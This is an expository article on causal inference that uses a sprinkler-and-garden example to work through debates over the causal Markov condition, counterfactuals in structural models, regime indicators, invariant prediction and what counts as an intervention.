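In the larger garden, the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain. Among dry-season days, the sprinkler's only parent is fixed, so any remaining variation in whether it runs must come from its noise. By the first two premises, this noise shouldn't be correlated with rain, so it switches the sprinkler on and off as a randomized experiment would. By the fourth premise, switching the sprinkler doesn't alter the equation for rain, and rain isn't an effect of the sprinkler. So it should rain on 10% of dry-season days whether or not the sprinkler runs.

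The same reasoning applies to any variable that has parents. If a variable has no parents, the first premise already implies that it is independent of each variable it doesn't affect, since neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

### Cartwright's objections

Cartwright published a critique in 2002. Hausman and Woodward thanked her for exposing "some gaps and difficulties" and restated the argument in 2004. She was not persuaded and raised three objections in *From metaphysics to method* (2006).

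She first argues that Hausman and Woodward's premise about manipulation is not the one they claim to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the familiar idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way will change E. But the argument about the sprinkler depends on the converse, that if changing the sprinkler in the right way changes the rain, then the sprinkler causes the rain. Someone could accept either claim without the other. This objection weakens the suggestion that everyone who uses causes to get results must accept the Markov condition, though it doesn't refute the proof.

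Her second objection is that the proof is invalid. Her chemical factory example shows where it might fail. We can override the equations for the chemical and the pollutant separately, but chance variation in the chemical doesn't act like an intervention, because the same chance event also produces the pollutant.

Hausman and Woodward could answer that the first premise also applies to noise, so noise terms that always agree must have a common cause. The argument then works, but only by excluding the factory from the start. In their other 2004 paper, they object that violations of the Markov condition also break the expected connection between which variables are independent under intervention and which are independent without it. The factory does break this connection, since its two products are dependent in normal running but independent when someone adds the chemical by hand. Cartwright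 can reply that she disputes this expectation.

Her third objection is that we can test causal claims without the Markov condition. In the chain Z → X → Y with dependent noise, regressing Y on X overstated the effect of X. If an experimenter sets X at random, the slope is correct, even though the noise terms of Z and Y remain dependent. Such an experiment requires the randomisation to be independent of the other causes of Y, but it does not require all the noise terms in the model to be independent of one another.

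Hausman and Woodward say that entangled particles are no counterexample to the argument from modularity to the Markov condition, because nobody can intervene separately on the two measurement outcomes and modularity therefore doesn't apply. Suárez and San Pedro disagree, arguing that an experimenter can influence the probabilities of the outcomes by choosing the direction in which to measure a particle's spin. They add that the Markov condition doesn't mention interventions, so we can ask whether it holds even where modularity doesn't apply. This seems right, and it means that an argument from modularity couldn't establish the condition for every system.

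### Steel's objection

In 2006, the philosopher Daniel Steel identified a gap in Hausman and Woodward's argument, and his objection doesn't depend on unusual physics. Their argument shows at most that a variable, given its parents, is independent of each non-effect taken singly, but the full Markov condition says it is independent of all its non-effects taken together.

Kitajima (北島) sets out Steel's counterexample in *ベイジアンネットワーク、共通原因、そして因果的マルコフ条件*, a Japanese paper on Bayesian networks and common causes. The example has three two-valued variables, A, B and C, and a graph with no arrows. The table gives the probability of each combination of values in 160ths, next to the probability it would have if the variables were jointly independent.

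| A | B | C | Steel's example | If jointly independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 27 | 22 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 22 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 38 | 33 |

Every pair of variables is independent. For example, A and B are both 1 with probability 32/160 = 0.2, which is 0.5 × 0.4. The distribution therefore doesn't violate the premise about correlations. But C is 1 with probability 50/160, or about 31%, and this falls to 5/32, or about 16%, when A and B are both 1, so the distribution doesn't factorise along the graph. This example is a milder version of the three bits that were independent in pairs but not jointly, and here every combination of values can occur.

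Variables that have parents can also be pairwise independent given those parents without being jointly independent. Kitajima shows this by adding a common cause D of A, B and C and using the same joint probability table for A, B and C at each value of D. Each pair is then independent given D, but the three variables together are not.

One repair is to state the premises for groups of variables. The first premise then says that if two groups are dependent, some member of one causes a member of the other or shares a common cause with it. Kitajima proves that the full Markov condition holds exactly when this premise holds and every variable with parents is independent, given those parents, of all its non-effects jointly.

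He also argues that the original premise about pairs is enough if every variable has an arrow to or from another, but a variant of Steel's example shows that it isn't. If A, B and C are each given one noisy copy, with independent noise in the copying, then every variable has a neighbour, all unconnected pairs are still independent, and each copy depends only on its original. But A, B and C are still jointly dependent, so the full condition fails.

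Steel also objects to the kind of intervention that modularity describes. Setting the sprinkler by hand breaks the arrow from the season, whereas the sprinkler's ordinary noise works alongside the season's influence. Modularity covers only what happens when someone breaks the arrow, so it doesn't establish that the ordinary noise is unrelated to the rest of the system. Steel thinks reformulating modularity could make the argument valid, but doubts that we would learn much new from it about why the Markov condition holds.

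The surviving version adds the premise that the noise terms are jointly independent. In a structural causal model, however, this premise and an acyclic graph already imply the Markov condition by the causal Markov theorem, so modularity isn't needed. Steel argued in 2005 that the result extends from deterministic systems to indeterministic ones. Drouet replied in *Is Determinism More Favorable than Indeterminism for the Causal Markov Condition?* (2009) that this extension requires abandoning the standard terminology of causal modelling, but saw value in Steel's idea that noise terms stand for something real.

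Modularity and independent noise therefore need separate support. Cartwright's factory, as she describes it, is modular but lacks independent noise, while the backwards garden has independent noise but is not modular.

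## What the equations add beyond the graph

A causal Bayesian network is enough to predict the effect of any intervention on its variables. We need the equations to answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Such questions matter when we judge past decisions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. But the doctors in the model mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have. They were right to withhold it from nearly all the untreated patients, since it would have saved only about 2% of those who died and killed about 89% of those who survived.

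### A counterfactual in the garden

Suppose that on a rainy-season day the sprinkler ran and the pavement was wet. Would it have been wet anyway?

1. Use what happened to narrow down the noise. With the sprinkler on in the rainy season, a wet pavement means that U_Y was below 0.9.
2. Replace the sprinkler's equation with X := 0 and keep the noise as it was.
3. Solve the equations again. The threshold is now 0.4, so the pavement is wet only if U_Y was below 0.4.

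Of the values below 0.9, 44% are also below 0.4, so the probability that the pavement would have been dry without the sprinkler is 56%.

We can't get this number from the network. Replacing U_Y with 1 − U_Y in part of the wetness equation, as we did earlier, leaves every observational and interventional probability the same, but it can change this number. If we make the replacement for rainy-season days with the sprinkler off, the pavement would have been wet without the sprinkler only if U_Y was above 0.6. A third of the values below 0.9 are above 0.6, so the probability that the pavement would have been dry rises to 67%.

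The network limits the answer to a counterfactual question but may not settle it. In the rainy season, the pavement is wet on 90% of days with the sprinkler on and 40% with it off, so it would be wet either way on between 30% and 40% of days. When the sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet, the probability that the pavement would have been dry with the sprinkler off is therefore between 56% and 67% in every Markovian model that fits these figures. It is 56% if we also assume that the sprinkler never keeps the pavement dry. Wang and colleagues call this kind of assumption monotonicity and point out that a causal DAG can't directly express it. The assumption compares two outcomes for the same case, only one of which can happen.

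### Two coins

Let X and U be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. In the copy model, Y := U. In the exclusive-or model, Y is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they match.

| X | U | Copy model: Y | Copy model: Y if X had been different | Exclusive-or model: Y | Exclusive-or model: Y if X had been different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
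| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, each combination of X and Y has probability 1/4, and setting either variable leaves the other a fair coin. So we can't distinguish the models by observing X and Y or by experimenting on them. But if X had been different, Y would have been the same in the copy model and the opposite in the exclusive-or model.

Bareinboim and colleagues use almost the same pair of models, with X as a treatment and Y as recovery. If a treated patient dies, one model implies that the patient would also have died without the treatment, and the other implies that the patient would have lived.

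A bet on a coin flip works like the exclusive-or model. In an example Wang and colleagues take from Peters and colleagues, you win $10,000 if you guess the flip correctly. Your choice of heads or tails doesn't affect your chance of winning. But if you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you the money.

If we read the arrows off the functions, the exclusive-or model has an arrow from X to Y and the copy model doesn't. Yet the graph with no arrow between X and Y is a causal Bayesian network for both. An arrow that comes from a function may therefore make no difference to the distribution that results from any intervention on the variables in the graph. In a causal Bayesian network, leaving out the arrow from X to Y means only that setting X doesn't change the distribution of Y, while in an SCM it has the stronger meaning that changing X alone never changes Y in any individual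 case.

Once we record U, we need the arrow to predict interventions, because the guess determines who gets the money when we know how the coin landed. So whether we need the arrow for this purpose can depend on which other variables we include.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues rank questions, from lowest to highest, as observational, interventional or counterfactual. For a given SCM, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every SCM that agrees with it on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher one. Answers to the lower-level questions then determine the answers to the higher-level ones. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the SCMs in which any level collapses have measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

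The observational distribution alone never determines the effects of interventions. If the variables are dependent, we can reproduce their joint distribution with a single noise term that determines all of them, so that setting one has no effect on the others. An effect can also exist between variables that are independent in the observational distribution. Suppose two fair coins each show 0 or 1, and let X be 1 if they match. Let Y be 1 if the first coin shows 1, or if X is 1 while the first coin shows 0 and the second shows 1. Without an intervention, that last case never occurs, because X is 0 when the coins differ, so X and Y are distributed like two independent fair coins. But setting X to 1 raises the probability that Y is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

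Interventional distributions sometimes determine counterfactual answers. If X := U and Y := X, setting X fixes Y, so every model with the same interventional distributions gives the same value of Y in each individual case once X is set. Such models have measure zero in the space of models. This is the sense of "almost never" in the theorem, and it isn't an estimate of how common such systems are. Many real devices, such as a lamp wired to a switch, behave almost exactly like this.

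The theorem concerns what we can infer from observational data alone, so it doesn't rule out causal inference that combines such data with assumptions. The truncated factorisation, for example, also uses a graph and the assumption of independent noise. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that many of the field's best-known results also combine data with assumptions.

Some counterfactual questions can be answered without the equations. For example, on the days when the gardener left the sprinkler off, how often would the pavement have been wet if the sprinkler had been on? If the owner keeps the sprinkler on every day, the pavement is wet on 75% of days. Days when the gardener would have run it account for 33 percentage points of this. The other 42 come from the half of days when the gardener would have left it off, so the answer is 0.42 / 0.5 = 84%. This calculation needs only an experiment,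 ordinary records and the assumption that who turns the sprinkler on makes no difference to the pavement.

### Independence across worlds

Independent noise has consequences for counterfactuals that the Markov factorisation doesn't capture. We can think of a variable's noise as a list of the values the variable would take, one for each setting of its parents. For example, the sprinkler would run in either season if U_X is below 0.2, only in the dry season if U_X is between 0.2 and 0.8, and in neither season if U_X is above 0.8.

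If the noise terms are independent, so are these lists. For example, whether the sprinkler would run today if it were the dry season must be independent of whether the pavement would be wet today if it were the rainy season. Statisticians call this a cross-world independence. No experiment can record both facts, since today can't be in both seasons.

Wang and colleagues count such constraints in a model with the same graph as season, sprinkler and wetness. The lists contain one entry for the season, two for the sprinkler and four for wetness. The joint distribution of these seven yes-or-no entries has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free numbers without any assumptions, and 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 if the noise is independent.

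Estimating the sprinkler's average effect by adjusting for the season requires a much weaker assumption than independent noise. Within each season, whether the gardener runs the sprinkler must be independent of whether the pavement would be wet with it on and, separately, of whether the pavement would be wet with it off. That leaves 123 free numbers, so independent noise adds 104 constraints that the estimate doesn't use. Most of them are cross-world constraints, which even a randomised experiment can't test.

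The extra constraints help separate direct from indirect effects. In the garden, the season's effects on wetness through rain and through watering cancel out. To isolate the effect through rain, we can ask how often the pavement would be wet in the dry season if the sprinkler did whatever it would have done that day in the rainy season. With independent noise, the answer is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%. Less rain therefore lowers the figure by 30 percentage points from the rainy season's 50%, and the extra watering raises it back to 50%.

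This calculation, known as the mediation formula, relies on cross-world independence. Without this assumption, the same experimental results are compatible with any answer from 0 to 30%, depending on how the sprinkler's rainy-season behaviour relates to the pavement's dry-season behaviour on the same day.

### Models that use one world at a time

Robins proposed a weaker model in 1986, called the "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph". *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) defines it alongside the model with independent noise. In Robins's model, if we choose one value for every variable and take only the matching entry from each list, those entries must be independent of one another. For example, if we choose the dry season with the sprinkler on, the sprinkler's dry-season behaviour must be independent of whether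 the pavement would be wet under those conditions. The model doesn't require the sprinkler's dry-season behaviour to be independent of the pavement's behaviour in the rainy season.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) notes that experiments could in principle verify all of the weaker model's restrictions. The model still implies the truncated factorisation, so we don't need the cross-world assumptions to predict the effects of interventions on the variables in the graph.

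Thomas Richardson and Robins later developed the single-world intervention graph for this approach. To draw it for the sprinkler, we split X into two points. One represents what the gardener would do and keeps the arrow from the season. The other represents the value someone sets and keeps the arrow to wetness, which we relabel Y(x). We can then use d-separation to find that the gardener's choice is independent of Y(x) given the season.

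This gives another way to answer the question about days with the sprinkler off. Of those days, 20% are in the dry season and 80% in the rainy season, so the pavement would have been wet on 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 84% of them if the sprinkler had been on. Pearl's do notation cannot express this question, because the question combines what the gardener actually did with what would have happened otherwise.

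A cross-world assumption can become testable if someone can separate the ways a cause acts. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (2019) describes this informally as splitting a treatment into components that each influence only one of its children. In the garden, the owner could give the gardener a wrong calendar, so that the gardener follows the rainy-season rule in dry weather. If the assumption is right, the pavement should be wet on 20% of those days.

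The cross-world assumptions are often easier to accept than one would expect from the figure of 104. They fail only if some factor links the sprinkler's behaviour in one season to the pavement's in the other. Anyone confident that no omitted factor affects both the sprinkler and the pavement has already ruled that out, but if that confidence is misplaced, experiments may never reveal it.

### Dawid's regime indicators

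The statistician Philip Dawid uses neither the functions nor the lists. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he treats causal inference as a way to help someone make a decision. He adds an indicator of the regime, which shows whether someone is intervening. For the sprinkler, it has three values: set on, set off, and left to the gardener. The indicator has no probability distribution, because it labels the circumstances in which the other variables arise.

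Causal assumptions then take the form of claims that certain distributions are the same in every regime. In the garden, we need two:

- the season has the same distribution in all three regimes;
- given the season and the state of the sprinkler, wetness has the same distribution in all three.

These give the same 75% as before for the regime in which the owner keeps the sprinkler on. The figure is 66% when the gardener turns the sprinkler on, so wetness depends on the regime as well as on the state of the sprinkler.

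Dawid draws the indicator as a square with an arrow into the variable it controls. The missing arrows from the indicator to season and wetness represent the two assumptions, and we can read off their consequences with d-separation. The other arrows have no further causal meaning. The arrow from season to sprinkler, for instance, doesn't imply that changing the season would change the sprinkler, since a common cause could also explain the association. We still need autonomy, but we state it as an explicit claim about which probabilities stay the same.

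Dawid distinguishes hypothetical questions, about what will happen in a new case if we act, from counterfactual ones, which contradict something we already know. Decisions require only the hypothetical kind, so someone deciding how to set X has no reason to care whether the copy model or the exclusive-or model is true. Dawid also objects to the determinism in structural equations. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) quotes a passage he wrote with Vanessa Didelez, in which they find it odd to make determinism "the cornerstone of a general theory of causality".

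Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, replied that Dawid's framework is compatible with causal graphs in many respects. Pearl has long defended determinism, partly by arguing that we can't define counterfactuals without it. Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality: Response to Pearl*, answered that Pearl had misunderstood the proposal because of his attachment to graphs without regime indicators.

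The approaches differ less on interventions than this exchange suggests. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) reformulates Dawid's theory in an essentially equivalent way that corresponds exactly to single-world intervention graphs. The approaches disagree more deeply about counterfactuals. A court deciding whether a drug killed a patient can't replace that question with one about future patients, but its need for an answer doesn't show that a definite one exists.

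### Counterfactuals without hidden determinism

In December 2025, Beckers published a compromise between Dawid's and Pearl's views. He agrees with Dawid that variables should stand for real features of the world and that chance needn't have a deterministic mechanism behind it. But he agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals can still have definite probabilities.

Beckers's argument against universal determinism works even if the world is deterministic at the finest level. Suppose a dial has three positions and nothing finer to describe, and Y copies its position. If we record only whether the dial is at 1, then Y is a matter of chance when the dial is at 2 or 3. Adding a variable that distinguishes position 2 from position 3 would remove the chance, but Beckers requires every combination of values to make sense. The new variable would therefore also have to take different values when the dial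 is at 1, which is impossible because there is only one way for the dial to be at 1.

One could object that the model should include the dial's position as a variable from the start, but Beckers answers that nobody has a criterion for choosing variables that doesn't assume the conclusion. His argument depends on there being a finest level of description, though he doubts anyone could show there isn't one.

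His rule applies to causally complete models, which leave out no causes, even causes of a single variable. In such a model, he treats a variable's would-be values under different settings of its parents as independent. Suppose the garden model is complete and U_Y represents pure chance. After a rainy-season day with the sprinkler on and the pavement wet, the probability that the pavement would have been dry without the sprinkler is then 1 − 0.4 = 60%. This is between the 56% and 67% we got from different equations.

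For the two coins, if only chance and possibly X affect Y, the probability that Y would have been different is 1/2. The rule gives a different answer for the bet, because the coin flip is a cause of the outcome and a complete model has to include it. Once the model includes it, we know for certain that the other guess would have won.

Beckers proves that his rule is equivalent to one that Galhotra and Halpern proposed in 2024, and notes that Dawid suggested the same independence in 2000. This agreement makes the rule attractive, but experiments can't confirm it because it concerns outcomes that can't occur together. Completeness is also hard to establish outside systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. In medicine or economics, a range like 56% to 67% is usually easier to defend than a single number.

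### Deriving the graph from interventions

The approaches so far start with a graph or with equations. In *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions*, Sadeghi and Soo (2023) start with a family of distributions, one for each variable, that describe what happens when we randomise that variable alone. One variable is a cause of another if the two are dependent when we randomise the first. Sadeghi and Soo define direct causes using conditional independences in the same family, and the direct causes determine the graph. They don't need structural equations, or even the undisturbed distribution, to construct the graph.

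Their main axiom is that causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The garden violates this axiom because the season affects the sprinkler and the sprinkler affects wetness, but the season's effects on wetness cancel out.

Sadeghi and Soo need further conditions to prove that the distributions satisfy the Markov property. One of them, composition, requires any variable independent of each of two others to be independent of the pair. This excludes Steel's example of three variables that are independent in pairs but not jointly. Additional axioms connect the interventional distributions to the undisturbed distribution, which then also has the Markov property for the derived graph.

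The exclusive-or model shows a limitation of these conditions. Randomising X leaves Y independent of X, so X doesn't count as a cause of Y, even if we include U and X determines Y once U is known. The three variables also violate composition. Sadeghi and Soo's theory covers many systems with loops or hidden common causes, but they identify some graphs for which intervening on one variable at a time can give the wrong direct causes.

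## Testing a causal reading against data and experiments

Data from an undisturbed system can test a causal graph only through the conditional independences it implies. Data from several settings can also show which equations stay the same when conditions change, and an experiment can test a particular arrow.

### Checking the implied independences

The garden graph implies that season and slipperiness are independent once we know whether the pavement is wet. We can test this by comparing how often wet pavement is slippery in each season. If the graph is right, both figures should be close to 90%.

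Suppose that fallen leaves make a wet pavement slightly more likely to be slippery in the rainy season, so that it is slippery 90% of the time in the dry season and 95% in the rainy one. The graph is then wrong because it has no arrow from season to slipperiness. But with records of only 100 wet days from each season, the test will probably not detect the difference. Even if the leaves had no effect, chance would produce a gap of five points or more over a quarter of the time. Passing the test therefore shows that any effect is too small to detect in the available data, while the missing arrow means that there is no effect at all.

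A failed test also doesn't show what is wrong, because the failure may come from a missing arrow or from dependent noise, as with the chain Z → X → Y earlier.

Passing the independence tests also does not establish which way the arrows point, because eight different graphs, including the backwards model's, imply exactly the same independences as the garden graph. Adding arrows from season and sprinkler to slipperiness would join every pair of variables, and no observational data could then contradict the graph. Adding an arrow as a precaution is often sensible, but it can remove a way to test the graph.

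### Looking for equations that stay the same

If a mechanism is autonomous, changes elsewhere in the system leave the variable's distribution given its parents as it was. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this to search for the parents. They choose one variable as the target and collect data from at least two settings, which may differ in anything except the target's own mechanism. The procedure has three steps:

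1. For every possible set of the other variables, including the empty set, test whether the target has the same distribution given that set in all the settings.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Name as causes only the variables that belong to every set that passed.

In the garden example, wetness is the target. In the first setting, the gardener controls the sprinkler. In the second, a timer runs it on 70% of days, whatever the season. The table shows one probability for each set of variables.

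| Set of variables | Probability compared | Gardener | Timer | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wet | 0.50 | 0.60 | No |
| Season | Wet, given rainy season | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| Sprinkler | Wet, given sprinkler on | 0.66 | 0.75 | No |
| Slipperiness | Wet, given slippery | 0.90 | 0.93 | No |
| Season, slipperiness | Wet, given rainy season and slippery | 0.90 | 0.96 | No |
| Sprinkler, slipperiness | Wet, given sprinkler off and slippery | 0.82 | 0.75 | No |
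| Season, sprinkler | Wet, given dry season and sprinkler on | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| All three | Wet, given dry season, sprinkler on and slippery | 0.93 | 0.93 | Yes |

Two sets pass, and both contain season and sprinkler, so the procedure correctly identifies these as the causes of wetness. It leaves out slipperiness, which is in only one set.

If the timer instead ran the sprinkler on 50% of days, the pavement would be wet on half the days in both settings. The empty set would then pass, and since it contains no variables, the procedure would identify no causes. The same happens when all the data come from one setting.

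This caution limits how often the procedure returns a false cause. Suppose each test wrongly rejects a set with probability at most 5%. The true parents then pass with probability at least 95%, and whenever they pass, every variable the procedure returns is one of them. The chance of returning even one false cause is therefore at most 5%, however many sets we test. We don't need to know which variables changed between the settings. The noise terms don't all have to be independent of one another either, as long as the target's noise is independent of the noise of its ancestors.

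The guarantee fails if the target's own mechanism differs between settings, for example if the owner put a roof over the garden in one of them. The true parents would then usually fail the test. Often every other set fails too and the procedure returns no causes, but a wrong set could pass. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, the procedure still tends to return only direct or indirect causes of the target.

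On simulated data from 100 kinds of linear model, the procedure kept its error rate at 5%, while the error rates of other methods reached 40% or more. Keeping the rate this low meant that it often missed true causes. It was best at finding the exact set of parents in 23 of the 100 cases, while a method that relies on non-normal noise was best in 54.

### Yeast genes and college degrees

A harder test used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked a different gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary yeast as one setting and the altered strains as another. They divided the altered strains into three groups and predicted the effects of each missing gene using only the other two groups, so they could check the predictions against a strain the procedure hadn't seen. When looking for causes of a gene's activity, they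 also left out any strain that lacked that gene.

A prediction counted as correct if, in the strain without the first gene, the second gene's activity was in the highest or lowest 1% of its distribution in ordinary yeast. Random guesses would be correct about 9% of the time.

Six of the procedure's eight checkable predictions were correct. Two methods that search for a whole graph each got two of their top eight right, and ranking pairs of genes by correlation got one or two right. Random guessing would get more than four right in fewer than one in a thousand attempts.

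The result depended on strict settings. When the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, nine of the procedure's 21 predictions were correct. They also think the data probably violate their assumptions of linear equations and no important hidden variables. The check counts indirect effects as correct, so it can't confirm that an arrow should run directly from one gene to the other. Still, six correct predictions out of eight is good evidence that stability across conditions carries causal information in a system nobody fully understands.

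The settings can also come from observational data. The researchers divided 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college, and looked for causes of getting a degree. Of 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the test. Only two variables had a clear effect across all of these sets: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree. Nobody could check this result. The method also requires distance from a college to be unrelated to the omitted causes of getting a degree, which is doubtful if families who care about education choose to live near colleges.

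### Intervening on a machine with known physics

Checking a graph by experiment is easiest when we already know how the system works. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices built for this purpose. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The other is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, and light sensors before, between and after the filters.

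Some of the equations come from physics. For example, the light reaching the last sensor should vary with the squared cosine of the angle between the filters. A curve of this form accounts for 93% to 99% of the variation in the measurements, depending on how bright the source is.

To test the arrow from the red light to a sensor, the researchers chose two settings that differed only in the brightness of the red light. They then repeated these steps many times:

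1. Wait for a random time of up to a second.
2. Choose one of the two settings by the computer's equivalent of a coin toss and apply it.
3. Wait for a fixed time and read the sensor.

Finally, they compared the distributions of the readings under the two settings. Randomising the order matters most in the wind tunnel, where the weather affects all the barometers. Without randomisation, a change in the weather could look like an effect of the fans.

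All 57 arrows in the light tunnel's basic graph passed. For each arrow, the probability of seeing such a large difference without any effect was below one in 100 billion. For one arrow in the wind tunnel, from the exhaust fan's power to the air pressure at the intake, this probability was 8.2%, above the usual 5% threshold.

Gamella and colleagues don't treat a missing arrow in these graphs as a claim that there is no effect. One pair of settings that makes a difference is enough to establish an arrow, but to establish that an arrow should be missing, we would have to compare every pair and be able to detect any difference, however small. Experiments therefore confirm arrows more easily than their absence, although a causal Bayesian network's predictions depend on the absences.

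The devices also allowed a direct test of whether causal equations are more stable when conditions change. Among models predicting the first sensor's infrared reading, the one that used only the reading's causes, the settings of the red, green and blue lights, had the most stable error across conditions. Models that also used other sensors predicted better under the original conditions but worse when an intervention affected those sensors.

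Programs that try to find the graph from data had mixed results. Two found the strong, roughly linear effects of the main light source but did poorly on the filters and some weaker lights. A third, which analyses measurements over time, did about as well as random guessing in the wind tunnel, even though it was designed for that kind of data. Simulations can make such methods look better than they are. A program that searches for equations found the squared-cosine law every time in simulated data with added noise, but on the real measurements its answer depended on its random starting point.

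Medical researchers often can't set the variable they care about directly, but they can compare treatments that reach it by different routes. Berzuini and Bernardinelli discuss evidence on two biological targets, HMGCR and PCSK9, that both affect LDL cholesterol. Acting on either one is associated with a similar reduction in coronary disease per unit of LDL reduction. This similarity would be a surprising coincidence if each target affected the heart mainly through a separate route, so it supports the view that lowering LDL itself reduces coronary disease. But both targets also act through a shared receptor pathway, which could produce the same similarity if it protected the heart in some way other than lowering LDL. An intervention that lowered LDL without affecting that pathway would distinguish the two explanations.

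### When an action counts as an intervention

In the light tunnel, the experimenters specify in advance which variable each command sets, but most systems have no such specification. Suppose the garden's owner keeps the sprinkler on every day, and half of the days are still in the dry season. The model with an arrow from sprinkler to season predicted that 80% would be. Its defender could reply that the owner must have interfered with the season as well as the sprinkler, and replacing both equations in the model does give exactly the right distribution.

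We would dismiss this reply because we know that taps don't affect the seasons, but it would be harder to dismiss if the variables were just called A and B. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that the usual definition of an intervention doesn't rule out such replies. Suppose an action counts as an intervention when its result meets essentially the three conditions in Pearl's definition of a causal Bayesian network: the chosen variables behave as specified, the others keep their distributions given their parents, and the graph still allows every dependence. Together, these conditions require the result to be exactly what the model predicts for that intervention. If the prediction fails, then by definition the action was a different intervention or none at all. No possible experiment can therefore refute a causal Bayesian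 network that fits the undisturbed data. Using the conditions to state what a correct model must predict is harmless. The reasoning becomes circular only when we also use them to decide which actions to compare with the predictions.

### Four reasonable requirements that lead back to the circle

Jørgensen and colleagues next ask whether some better rule could link actions to interventions. They consider four requirements:

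- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
- An action that creates a dependence the graph forbids doesn't count as an intervention.

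Any rule that satisfies all four conditions is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution, even though each condition sounds reasonable. To prove this, suppose an action counts as keeping the sprinkler on.

1. The action can't have created any forbidden dependence, so the resulting distribution factorises along the graph.
2. We can therefore describe an intervention, possibly on every variable at once, for which the model predicts exactly this distribution. Add it to the list of interventions.
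3. Since the result matches, the action also counts as this new intervention.
4. Adding to the list changes nothing else, so the action still counts as keeping the sprinkler on.
5. An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results. The model must therefore have predicted the same distribution for keeping the sprinkler on, and that prediction was correct.

Under any such rule, an action counts as an intervention only if the model's prediction comes true. To make a model refutable, we have to drop one of the requirements. Allowing interventions to create dependences that the graph rules out isn't enough, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables rules out none.

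### Three ways out

One could count an action as an intervention on a variable whenever it gives that variable the specified distribution, whatever else it does. The same action can then count as several interventions with different predictions. In the garden example, keeping the sprinkler on counts as do(X = 1), and the reversed model fails because it predicts the wrong share of dry-season days.

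This rule works well if every available action changes only one mechanism. But if the owner also scatters sand on the pavement whenever the sprinkler runs, the rule rejects the correct model too. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case in which every action changes two variables at once, and the true graph fails while the reversed one passes.

Another option is to recognise only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its parents completely. One version of this rule counts any variable that becomes independent of its parents as set by the action. When the owner keeps the sprinkler on, the season no longer varies with it. In the reversed model the sprinkler is a parent of the season, so the season, oddly, counts as set too, and the experiment does not rule the model out.

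The earlier policy of watering half as often is a milder action, and it does refute the reversed model. The season and the sprinkler are still dependent, so in the reversed model this counts as an intervention on the sprinkler alone, which now runs on 25% of days. The reversed model predicts that 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% of days will be in the dry season, but the true figure is still 50%. The policy doesn't refute the original model, because the sprinkler still depends on its parent, the season, so the policy isn't a perfect intervention on the sprinkler in that model.

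The third option is to count only the simplest action that sets the variable to the required value. Suppose someone wants to know how a week of smoking would affect their heart, and the volunteers in a study take up both smoking and vigorous exercise. Their behaviour doesn't count, because taking up smoking alone would be simpler.

This matches common sense, but we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the model itself. In an example from the paper, a player can move to any of three positions on the left or three on the right. Two of the left-hand positions win, so a model based on random moves predicts that going left wins two-thirds of the time. The prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left-hand position at random. But if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the player always ends up at the nearest position, which loses.

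### Total cholesterol again

The ambiguity of "set total cholesterol" can now serve as a test of a model. Jørgensen and colleagues use a simplified system in which LDL and HDL are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Heart disease is a numerical score:

heart disease := 2 × LDL − HDL + noise,

where the noise also has mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher who records only total cholesterol and heart disease draws an arrow from the first to the second.

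Total cholesterol is LDL + HDL, so its variance is 2. Its covariance with heart disease is 2 − 1 = 1. The slope of heart disease on total cholesterol is therefore 1/2, and the researcher's model predicts that raising mean total cholesterol by 1 will raise the mean heart disease score by 0.5.

Suppose an action raises mean LDL by 1 and leaves HDL unchanged. Mean total cholesterol rises by 1, as the intervention requires, but the mean heart disease score rises to 2. This refutes the model under either the rule for perfect interventions or the rule that ignores an action's other effects. The researcher can see that the prediction failed without knowing that LDL and HDL exist.

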